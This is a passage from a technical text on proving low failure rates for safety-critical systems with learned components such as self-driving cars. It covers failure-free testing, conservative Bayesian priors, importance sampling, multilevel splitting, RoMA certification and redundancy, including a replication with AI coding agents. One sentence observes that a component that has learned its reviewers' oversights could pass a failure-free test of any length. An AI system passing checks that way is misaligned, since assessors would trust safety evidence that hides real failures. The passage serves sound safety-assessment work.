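The same hourly limit is much harder to demonstrate for a car's camera. At ten images a second, 30 million hours of driving produce about a trillion images. A thousand computers could process them in two weeks, but labelling them all at ten seconds each would take about 1.7 million years of full-time work. Somebody would also have to record the 30 million hours of driving, and faster processing would not shorten that. Replaying a recording also cannot show what would have happened if the component had steered differently.

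Testers need not label every image, because the test only has to detect hazardous failures. Reviewers could examine only the moments when the camera disagrees with another sensor, although they would overlook any pedestrian that both sensors had missed. Wiesbrock notes that collecting enough labelled data is usually very time-consuming and suggests generating test cases by simulation. A simulator can record where it places each pedestrian, so labelling takes almost no extra work. Testers can also generate dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards. They must then show that the simulated images are realistic enough.

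Fast execution therefore helps most when inputs are plentiful and a program can check the answers. A small network that approximates a slow numerical calculation would suit this kind of testing, because the original calculation can supply the correct output. Most camera systems don't suit it unless the target allows a relatively high failure rate. For example, demonstrating Pai's limit of 2×10⁻⁴ misses per no-entry sign would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. Other evidence may reduce the amount of testing. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, strong prior confidence in a car's safety cuts the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million.

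### What the calculation assumes

These numbers hold only if the system stays the same throughout the test. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running continuously collects about 2.2 million hours in three months. If the developer releases an update every three months and treats each version as new, it cannot demonstrate a rate below about 1.4×10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence for any version, however many years the fleet runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall rate might stay roughly constant if a simple, unchanging safety system prevents most accidents. They call this only a first approximation, because a change to the learned part also changes the failures that the safety system must handle.

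The test conditions must also match those in service. The train's obstacle detector described earlier has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour in clear weather and 10⁻⁴ in heavy rain. On a route with heavy rain 1% of the time, its overall rate is about 1.1×10⁻⁶, which narrowly misses a target of 10⁻⁶. If the test required three million hours without a failure, the detector would pass less than 4% of the time in representative conditions, but 74% of the time if all the testing took place in clear weather. If the target had to be met in heavy rain as well, the testers would need three million hours of heavy rain, which would take 300 million hours on that route.

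Littlewood reports that the tests experts relied on in the safety assessment of Sizewell B's software were intensive but not statistically representative of the demands the software would meet, so nobody could derive a failure probability directly from the results. (Engineers ran the large statistical test described above only after licensing.) The experts also considered the development process and an analysis of the code. They concluded that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, but not the 10⁻⁴ originally required.

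Separate hours of exposure must also be independent, or nearly so. If failures come in bursts of ten on average, a system with one failure per million hours has only one burst per ten million hours. It has a 74% chance of completing a three-million-hour test without a failure, although the formula gives 5%. Counting each burst as one failure removes this error, but the target must then also be a rate of bursts.

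Test hours from many copies running in parallel can also provide less evidence than their total suggests. Ten thousand relays can each fail independently, but ten thousand copies of a frozen network normally give the same output for the same image, so they provide more evidence than one copy only if they receive different images. A thousand cars in one city on one snowy morning, for example, may all encounter the same unusual conditions.

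Finally, the testers must recognise every hazardous failure. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the failure-free test must last −ln(α)/(dλ) hours, so a team that overlooks half the failures needs a test twice as long. This correction works only if the testers know d and are equally likely to notice every kind of failure. If the component has learned its reviewers' oversights from their labels, it could pass a failure-free test of any length.

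## Combining test results with prior evidence

The result of a failure-free test does not include what engineers already knew about the system. They may have watched it run for years in another city, or verified the part that stops the car in an emergency. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. It can shorten a test considerably, but only if the engineers can justify their earlier confidence, which is difficult for a learned component.

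### Updating a belief about a failure rate

An assessor who does not know the failure rate λ can describe the uncertainty with a probability distribution, called the prior. After the test, the assessor uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior to a new distribution, called the posterior. This means multiplying the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescaling so that the total is one. If the system failed x times in T hours, the probability of the observed results is proportional to λˣ·exp(−λT).

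The gamma distribution is a convenient prior, with a density proportional to λᵃ⁻¹·exp(−bλ) and a mean of a/b. If testing produces x failures in T hours, multiplying the prior by λˣ·exp(−λT) gives another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + T in place of b.

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁴ per hour and the assessor starts with a = 1 and b = 10,000 hours. The mean rate is then 10⁻⁴, and the system has a 63% probability of meeting the target. After 30,000 hours without a failure, b is 40,000, the mean has fallen to 2.5×10⁻⁵ and the probability has risen to 98%. With one failure in those hours, the probability would be 91%.

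Unlike a classical confidence level, the 98% is the probability, given the prior, that this particular system meets the target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two have very different meanings, although people use both the same way to make decisions.

If a is 1 and b is almost zero, the prior is flat, giving equal weight to every rate. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds λ is then exp(−λT), the same expression as in the classical failure-free test, so the assessor needs failure-free testing for about three times the claimed mean to reach 95% confidence. The assessor can justify a shorter test only if the prior gives more weight to low rates.

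### Even odds of another failure-free period

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used the flat prior to calculate how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep going. After T failure-free hours, the posterior density of the rate is T·exp(−λT). The chance of surviving another t hours is exp(−λt), averaged over this posterior:

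P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ exp(−λt)·T·exp(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, hence the even odds. A system would need 19 failure-free years to have a 95% chance of surviving another year.

The result assumes that the failure rate is constant and that neither the system nor its environment changes. It also requires a record with no failures. With one failure in the first T hours, the chance of no failure in the next T hours falls to one in four.

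The even odds also depend on the flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. A prior with a = ½ and b near zero, which favours low rates, would raise the chance to 71%. They considered shrinking both a and b to zero to represent total ignorance, but if the test produces no failures, the posterior has an infinite total and cannot be used for prediction.

The second example uses a more informative prior. The assessor needs to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours, after it has passed a test of only a thousand hours. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 hours supports that conclusion, but it gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The test raises that chance only to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

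### The least favourable prior

A gamma prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, but an assessor rarely has enough evidence to justify that much detail. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the unsupported details can determine the conclusion.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car's probability of a fatal failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per mile, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁸. If the remaining 10% of the prior is at 10⁻⁶ per mile, about 750,000 failure-free miles are enough, because a car that dangerous would probably have failed by then. If the 10% is just above 10⁻⁸, the car needs 83 million failure-free miles. The assessor may have no evidence that favours either prior, yet the second requires 111 times as much driving as the first.

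Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by asking the assessor for only a partial belief. It then uses the least favourable prior, meaning the one that gives the claim the least support among all those consistent with the belief. Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. Let X be the unknown probability of a death per mile. The assessor states

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_L) = 1

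Here ε is the developer's goal and θ is the confidence, before road testing, that the car meets it. The lower bound p_L allows for accidents that no software could prevent, such as a burst tyre on a motorway. Zhao and colleagues set p_L at 10⁻¹⁵.

Suppose the car then drives n miles with k deaths, and the developer claims that X is at most p, where p is greater than ε. According to their theorem, the least favourable prior has all its probability at two points, x₁ and x₃, and the resulting confidence in the claim is

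θ·L(x₁) / [θ·L(x₁) + (1 − θ)·L(x₃)], where L(x) = xᵏ·(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The proof divides the possible values of X into three ranges: up to ε, between ε and p, and above p. All the probability in each range can be placed at a single point without changing the confidence. Probability in the middle range can only raise confidence in the claim, so the worst prior has none there. The last step moves the two remaining points to the positions that lower the confidence the most.

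If there were no deaths, x₁ is ε and x₃ is just above p. The good cars are then only as good as the assessor promised, and the bad cars are as hard as possible to tell apart from acceptable ones. For small probabilities, the distance needed for confidence c is

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

With ε = 10⁻⁹, p = 10⁻⁸ and c = 0.95, this gives the following distances. The classical test requires 300 million miles.

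| Prior confidence θ that X is at most 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 571 million |
| 0.5 | 327 million |
| 0.56 | 300 million |
| 0.9 | 83 million |
| 0.95 | None |

An assessor with 50% confidence in such a strict goal needs more miles than a classical tester who states no prior belief, because the least favourable prior puts all the doubt just above the limit, where it takes the most driving to remove. The classical distance is the same as under a flat prior, which puts most of the doubt on very high failure rates that a short drive would rule out.

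Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human death rate and the goal at a hundredth of that rate. With θ = 0.9, the car must drive the 69 million miles mentioned earlier, a quarter of the classical distance. With θ = 0.1, it must drive 476 million miles.

The prior belief has to be stricter than the claim. If the assessor were 90% confident only that the car met the limit of 10⁻⁸, good cars could be exactly at the limit and bad cars just above it, and no amount of driving would distinguish them. For the same reason, the method cannot support a claim stricter than ε.

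If there is 90% confidence before testing that the system meets a goal ten times stricter than the limit, the test is shorter by a factor of 3.6, whatever the limit is. For an aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this reduces the test from three billion hours to 830 million, which would still take a thousand units running continuously 95 years.

### Failures, updates and new cities

In the worked example with θ = 0.9, a single death raises the required distance from 83 million miles to about 1.7 billion. A classical test planned to allow one death would need only 474 million. The distance rises so much because the least favourable prior now puts the good cars at p_L, where a death is almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not one of them. The result therefore depends on the lower bound p_L, which hardly mattered before. Raising p_L from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce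 the distance to about a billion miles.

Zhao and colleagues also consider cars that have caused 43 deaths and are claimed to have a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. Supporting this claim requires 79 billion miles with their method and 6.4 billion with a uniform prior. They compare both figures with the 5 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance supports only the weaker claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

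Their second theorem covers a car that moves to a new city or receives a major update. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million failure-free miles it needed. If φ is 1, all those miles count for the new version, which needs no more. If φ is 0.99, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 0.8, about 170 million.

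At φ = 0.8, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor has more evidence. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the strict goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. In the worst case, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just above the limit. An excellent record for the old version would be expected in this case, so beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles by the old version increase the distance that the new one must drive.

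This is discouraging for developers who retrain a component every few months, because it is hard to be 99% confident that retraining did no harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulation and libraries of regression tests, which repeat cases that earlier versions passed, could support φ. A later proposal, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping", is to deploy cars in stages. Each stage relies on a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period, and experience from that stage then supports a larger one.

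### Conservative for one claim, optimistic for another

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the worst-case probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. Salako and Muhammad emphasise that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and set of observations.

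Suppose the car in the worked example has driven one million miles without a death, and θ is 0.9. Reusing the two-point prior from the table would give a chance of a death in the next mile of about 1.9×10⁻⁹. The correct worst case is about 4×10⁻⁸, or 21 times as high. The worst-case prior places the remaining 10% of the probability near a rate of 10⁻⁶, which is high enough to raise the estimate substantially, even though a car with that rate could easily drive a million miles without a death.

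The method's results may also not be conservative if its model of failures is wrong. Zhao and colleagues assume that every mile has the same probability of a death, independently of the others, and they plan to add correlation later. Salako and Muhammad report that earlier work by Salako and Zhao, which allowed for correlated failures, found that small departures from independence had a significant effect. For perception, some Bayesian models let the failure rate vary with the environment instead of assuming one overall rate, according to *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating performance in particular situations.

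### What could justify the prior?

Most of the reduction in test miles in the worked example comes from θ, so a critic can fairly object that the method replaces driving with opinion. Zhao and colleagues reply that θ should be based on evidence.

The development process is one possible source of prior evidence, but Littlewood considers it weak for two reasons. There are few records of how reliable software made by a given process turned out to be, and even good records would give only an average, from which any particular program might differ. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what reliability they can claim from following its process.

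They also argue that good practice is evidence that software may have no faults, rather than that its failure rate is below a particular limit. Such evidence is useful for a program simple enough to have no faults, such as a basic safety monitor, but a pedestrian detector almost certainly fails on some inputs.

Partial verification is more promising. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a conventional safety subsystem that can stop the car, because engineers can verify it by established methods. The belief is then about the whole car, and little of it comes from confidence in the learned component. The subsystem must also be able to prevent the accidents by itself. If it relies on the learned detector to detect people in the road, verifying the brake command does little to show that it can prevent accidents. Proofs can also be wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records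 how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Measurements of a network's robustness could also contribute to θ if they are made under conditions similar to those of use.

Evidence from earlier versions of the system can enter through φ or through a reliability-growth model fitted to their failures. Zhao and colleagues reject such models as direct proof of safety but think that one could supply a prior. The model's very confident predictions would first need a good record, meaning that about 99% of the statements it made with 99% confidence turned out to be true. Researchers have rarely checked whether these models have such a record.

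The most direct source of evidence for θ is the record of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues describe θ as essentially the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. By a standard rule for such estimates, if N earlier systems all met the goal, the next one has a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) of meeting it, so θ = 0.9 requires eight earlier systems. But showing that one system met a goal of 10⁻⁹ per mile takes about 3 billion failure-free miles, so the eight would need 24 billion miles to reduce the new car's requirement by 217 million. If they drove those miles in ordinary service, no extra driving would be needed, but the first cars of a new kind have no such predecessors. It is also unclear what makes two learned components similar, since retraining the same network on different data can change its failure region.

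Zhao and colleagues (2019) call the problem of supporting strong enough priors for self-driving cars "unsolved", and in 2020 they say it still needs investigation. They claim only that the method removes the risk of hidden optimism in the prior, and they accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, describe converting doubts about assumptions into a confidence figure as "very much a research topic".

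The objection is therefore strong for a target such as 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, but much weaker for looser ones. Pai's limit for the no-entry sign detector is 2×10⁻⁴ misses per sign, which takes about 15,000 real approaches to demonstrate. If the developer were 90% confident that the rate was at most 2×10⁻⁵, about 4,200 would be enough. A simulator could provide much of that confidence. With a flat prior, 150,000 simulated approaches without a miss give a 95% probability that the rate in simulation is at most 2×10⁻⁵. Claiming only 90% confidence allows 5% for the possibility that the detector does worse on a real taxiway than in the simulator. An assessor who thought 10% more realistic would set θ at 0.85 and ask for about 6,700 real approaches.

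## Estimating rare failures from simulation and robustness measurements

Even in a simulator, measuring a rare failure takes a great many test runs. If a failure has probability p per run, the estimate from n random runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). Reducing this error to 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs when p is 10⁻⁶. Statisticians have two kinds of shortcut. One is to make dangerous situations more common in the simulator than in reality and correct the estimate for this afterwards. The other is to start from individual inputs, such as camera images, and measure how often small changes cause the component to make an error.

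### Finding failures and estimating their rate

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals of safety evaluation. Verification tries to establish whether any failure is possible, falsification searches for examples of failure, and estimation measures how often failures occur. The paper considers the failure rate of a car in city traffic more informative than proof that the car can fail, which is trivial to show.

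Suppose a falsification tool produces 500 crashes in 1,000 simulated trips by making a pedestrian step out from behind a van at the worst possible moment. The tool's output would be the same whether this happens on one real trip in 10,000, causing about 5 crashes per 100,000 trips, or on one in ten million, causing about 5 per 100 million. To calculate a crash rate, the tester must know how often each scenario occurs in use and how likely the tool was to generate it. A search that adapts until it finds a crash often doesn't record the second probability.

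Wiesbrock raises a similar objection to combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of conditions with few tests. Without information about how often each combination occurs, the results are not valid for the intended use.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester chooses the probabilities and so can correct for them. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each scenario has a weight

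w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If f(x) is 1 when scenario x leads to a hazardous failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)·w(xᵢ)

A failure in a scenario that the test samples 1,000 times more often than it occurs in operation counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test's sampling distribution, q(x), is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

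Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one of every 100,000 encounters with a car. The car hits the pedestrian in 2% of these cases and never in other encounters, so the collision probability is 2×10⁻⁷ per encounter. Random sampling would need 500 million simulated encounters to produce 100 collisions. Instead, the tester makes half of the encounters sudden ones, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2×10⁻⁵. A test of 10,000 encounters then produces about 100 collisions, and the estimate is

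100 × 2×10⁻⁵ / 10,000 = 2×10⁻⁷

The standard error is still about 10%, with 50,000 times fewer runs.

Suppose the car also fails to detect anyone carrying a large mirror. One encounter per million involves such a person and always ends in a collision, so the true probability is 1.2×10⁻⁶, six times the estimate. The test includes about 5,000 ordinary encounters, so it has only a 0.5% chance of including a mirror. In the other 99.5% of tests, the tester reports about 2×10⁻⁷ with a 10% error. The reported error is small because the tester calculates it from the spread of the results, which doesn't reflect failures that never appeared.

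The method is still correct on average, but that is little help to a tester who runs the test once. The average is correct only because one test in 200 includes a mirror. Ordinary encounters have a weight of about 2, so the single collision in that test would raise the estimate to about 2×10⁻⁴, more than 160 times too high.

Running a large random sample alongside the weighted one is a sensible precaution. If about three million random encounters produce no unexpected failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the combined probability of undiscovered failures in the simulator is no more than 10⁻⁶ per encounter. Many simulators could run that many encounters, but a bound of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion.

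### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows which scenarios are dangerous. Multilevel splitting, which engineers also use in a form called subset simulation, approaches them in stages. It needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to disaster, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these becomes the first level.
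2. Make slightly altered copies of those 100, for example by changing the pedestrian's speed, until there are 1,000 again. Accept only copies with a gap below the level, and choose the changes so that scenarios keep their real proportions.
3. Keep the 100 smallest gaps among these, and repeat until the level reaches a collision.

The collision probability p is the product of the proportions kept at each level. If a tenth of the runs are kept each time, six levels reach 10⁻⁶ in about 6,000 runs. If all the runs were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%, and random sampling would need 18.5 million runs to match it. In practice the error is larger because the copies resemble their originals. The method still needs far fewer runs than random sampling for very rare failures because, as Dong and colleagues explain, the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead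 of in proportion to 1/p.

Splitting relies on near misses that lead towards the failure, but a pedestrian with a mirror may not produce any. If the detector recognises someone with a slightly smaller mirror in good time, the gap stays wide up to the edge of the failure region. Suppose such a region has a probability of 10⁻⁵, while sudden step-outs cause collisions with a probability of 10⁻⁶. There is a 1% chance that any of the first 1,000 runs falls in the region. If none does, the later runs probably all descend from sudden step-outs, and the tester reports 10⁻⁶ when the true collision probability is 1.1×10⁻⁵. Ten repetitions might agree closely, but there is a 90% chance that none of their initial samples would fall in the region.

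### Faster sampling methods from 2020 and 2023

Sinha and colleagues designed neural bridge sampling to move more efficiently between levels. Instead of discarding runs above a level, they reduce the probability of safer scenarios smoothly. If f(x) is now a safety score and γ is the threshold for failure, they multiply the probability of each scenario above the threshold by

exp(−β·(f(x) − γ))

Failures keep their full probability. β starts at zero, which is equivalent to ordinary random sampling, and rises in steps until enough of the samples are failures.

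The smooth change lets the method use the gradient of the safety score to move scenarios towards failure. At each step, the method estimates the ratio by which the total probability has shrunk. Multiplying these ratios together, and then by the final proportion of failures, gives the failure probability. An intermediate "bridge" distribution links each pair of successive steps. A neural network reshapes the distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate.

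Sinha and colleagues report that their method outperformed competing methods in three applications: a formally verified system under changed conditions, the design of high-precision rockets and a comparison of two learned navigation systems. They assume that the distribution of scenarios is known, so every failure lies within the modelled domain by definition. The gradient also does not help find an isolated failure region if the score around it is flat.

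In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan introduced dense reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated traffic around the vehicle under test. According to Mcity, the university's test centre for automated vehicles, the method removes the long periods when other road users behave as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. The trained traffic then produces those moments more often. The team tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated vehicles, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

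If the same factors applied to deaths, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the speed-up comes from dangerous behaviour by other road users, and the learned component may fail for other reasons. A simulated car does not test camera-based recognition unless the software also draws it realistically into the camera's images.

### Sampling error and simulation error

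None of these methods corrects an unrealistic simulator. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, separate the two kinds of error. Feng, who supervised this work, and his co-authors argue that developers should try to prove that a system's risk is below a threshold θ, since proving that a complex system is safe in every scenario is impractical. They show that it is enough to satisfy

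estimate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

The system error arises because the simulated vehicle behaves differently from the real one, and the environment error arises because the simulated world differs from the real one.

Suppose that, in the importance sampling example, pedestrians really step out suddenly in one encounter in 20,000, not one in 100,000. The real car also brakes later than the simulated one and hits 5% of these pedestrians instead of 2%. Leaving the mirrors aside, the terms are:

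| Term | Size per encounter |
|---|---|
| Estimate from the simulator | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Sampling error (two standard errors) | 0.4×10⁻⁷ |
| System error | 3×10⁻⁷ |
| Environment error | 20×10⁻⁷ |

The true probability is 2.5×10⁻⁶, more than twelve times the estimate. Running the simulator longer would reduce only the sampling error, the smallest of the four terms.

He and colleagues also suggest using formal methods to prove that a large set of normal scenarios is safe, and then sampling only from the rest. They prove that this reduces the sampling error but leaves the system and environment errors unchanged. They propose ways to estimate those two errors, such as comparing simulated and real runs, but call this challenging and report no measurements of either. They would also repeat the proof after every software update. Their plan is a useful account of what a proof would need, but they have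 not yet produced one for a real vehicle.

Reducing the environment error can take less real data than measuring collisions directly. In the example, it takes about two million recorded encounters to observe 100 sudden step-outs, but 40 million to observe 100 collisions. The recordings can come from ordinary traffic, so the car does not need to be present.

The tester can do this only for situations that somebody has thought of. If the simulator contains no mirrors, simulation cannot reveal the problem. Real traffic would need about three million encounters to have a 95% chance of including one. Dong and colleagues defend simulation provided it is demonstrably realistic, covers enough scenarios and is validated with some real-world testing.

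### The cell-based model of Dong and colleagues

The weighted sum that Dong and colleagues use to combine cells with the operational profile, described earlier, needs an error proportion for each cell. They get it by measuring robustness, meaning how well a classifier's answers withstand small changes to the input. For the classifier of points in a square, they worked as follows:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. Points with different labels were at least 0.004013 apart, so they made each cell 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 cells.
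2. Test random points in each cell and record the proportion of wrong answers. If a cell contains labelled data, the label supplies the correct answer. A cell with conflicting labels counts as always wrong.
3. Calculate the weighted sum, and combine the uncertainties in the error proportions and the profile to obtain an upper bound.

They applied the model to this classifier and to two others with artificial data.

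| Data | Error rate on the ordinary test set | Estimate from cells | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In every case, the error rate on the ordinary test set is above the supposed upper bound, and with sparse data it is almost ten times as high. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap in the original example as a sign that the classifier is robust. But they assume that their dataset represents real use, and if the test data does too, the ordinary error rate directly estimates the same failure probability. A small test set could explain part of the gap, but the upper bounds still look far too low.

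One likely reason is that the model takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct in cells without labelled data, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong counts as perfect. The regions that matter most for safety are those where the classifier does worse than random guessing, and Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is a strong one if such regions exist.

Images make the problem harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore test small neighbourhoods around randomly selected images and weight the results by the operational profile. Their bound does not account for uncertainty in the weights or in each neighbourhood's error proportion. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each neighbourhood took 6.74 seconds to test, so testing a million one after another would take 78 days. Even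 a large sample around recorded images would probably miss a kind of scene that appears in one in a million images.

The model has been more useful for comparing versions of a component. It gave a lower failure probability for the simulated underwater robot after adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. Dong and colleagues then tried the same training on a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a measure of robustness alone would not have revealed. They warn that such a large loss can make a robot less reliable overall.

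### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, extrapolates from altered inputs to failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. Levy and Perl base their 2026 certification proposal on it and on its extension, gRoMA. (Levy co-developed both tools.)

RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one image, each within a set limit of change. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, applies a mathematical transformation to make them fit. Let m be their mean, s their standard deviation and c the confidence at which a wrong answer counts as a failure. The estimate is

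P(failure) = 1 − Φ((c − m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an image give a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and c is 0.5. The threshold c is then five standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA's estimate is about 3×10⁻⁷. No copy came close to failing, and the estimate comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. If the standard deviation were really 0.066, the probability would be almost ten times as high. The error would be larger still if one altered copy in 10,000 fell in a narrow region where the confidence in a wrong answer jumps to 0.9. The true probability would then be about 10⁻⁴, but a sample of 1,000 would miss the region 90% of the time. A check for normality would not detect the region, because the other values would still fit the curve.

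gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of correctly classified images in one category, such as "pedestrian", and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, to calculate a margin of error.

Levy and Perl report a comparison of RoMA's estimates with exact counts on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks have only 300 neurons, few enough for an algorithm to calculate the true proportion of failing inputs. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. In another comparison, on text with random typing errors, RoMA gave robustness scores of 94.44% and 93.94%, against true scores of 94.61% and 93.84%.

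Agreement within 1% is good evidence for RoMA when failures are common. But a system that fails once in a million is 99.9999% robust. An estimate of 99.5% would be within 1% of that, yet it implies 5,000 times as many failures. To support a claim near 10⁻⁶, a comparison would have to show that RoMA accurately estimates failure probabilities of about that size on networks where the exact answer is known.

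### Certification with RoMA

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances to test, and that the developer use gRoMA to show that the system meets the limit. For automatic emergency braking, they suggest dividing the risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weighting each by how often it occurs. They present this as a proof of concept, report no measured failure probability, and leave certifying a real system to future work.

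They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence. For a margin of error t, the number is

n = −ln(0.01)/(2t²)

With t at 10⁻⁹, this comes to about 2.3×10¹⁸ images, even if RoMA's estimate for every image were zero. Processing them at a billion a second would take 73 years. An ordinary failure-free test would need only 4.6 billion images to establish the same limit with the same confidence, and it would not depend on a fitted curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative, but here the bounds make the proposed certificate unattainable.

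Levy and Perl warn that the method could certify an unsafe system if random sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic failure region. A more favourable bound would not solve this problem.

When the data does not fit a normal distribution, they suggest narrowing or changing the range of disturbances until it does, and stating which parts remain uncertified. This keeps the statistics valid, but the excluded disturbances may be the ones that cause unusual behaviour. If real glare is among them, the authority cannot use the certificate to answer its question about glare.

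The approach suits much looser limits. With 23,000 representative images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. If RoMA's estimates average below 1% and its curve fits well enough, this could support a claim that a certain level of camera noise changes less than 2% of correct detections. An independent laboratory could repeat the test after every update, because it needs no access to the network's internals. The test would show whether the new version had become more sensitive to noise, but not how often the car would hit someone.

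## Using redundancy and monitors to reach a lower rate

Showing that a component fails on at most one demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, whereas showing one in 100 million would take about 300 million. Designers therefore often set a modest target for the learned component and add a second means of protection so that the whole system fails much less often. A train might have two obstacle detectors, either of which can apply the brakes, or one detector and a monitor that takes over when the detector goes wrong. The benefit depends on how often the second part fails on the same demands as the first.

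### Independent and shared failures

Suppose two channels, A and B, each fail once in 10,000 demands, and either one can bring the system to a safe state. The system fails only if both fail on the same demand:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and the system fails only when both do. If the channels fail independently, the system's failure probability is 10⁻⁸. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that also makes the other fail, it is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher.

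A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. Even when such failures are a small share of component failures, they dominate the system's failure probability. Making the other 99% of component failures ten times rarer would still leave that probability at about 10⁻⁶. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would not help.

Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults occur independently in hardware with separate housings, separate power supplies and good shielding. These precautions do nothing about design faults, so a second copy of the same frozen network protects only against hardware failures.

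### Knight and Leveson's experiment

One approach is N-version, or multiversion, programming, in which several teams write different programs from the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

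Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. According to Butler and Finelli, the experiment rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors instead of students. The agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, and 48 of them passed the acceptance test. The post compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if failures were independent.

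| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

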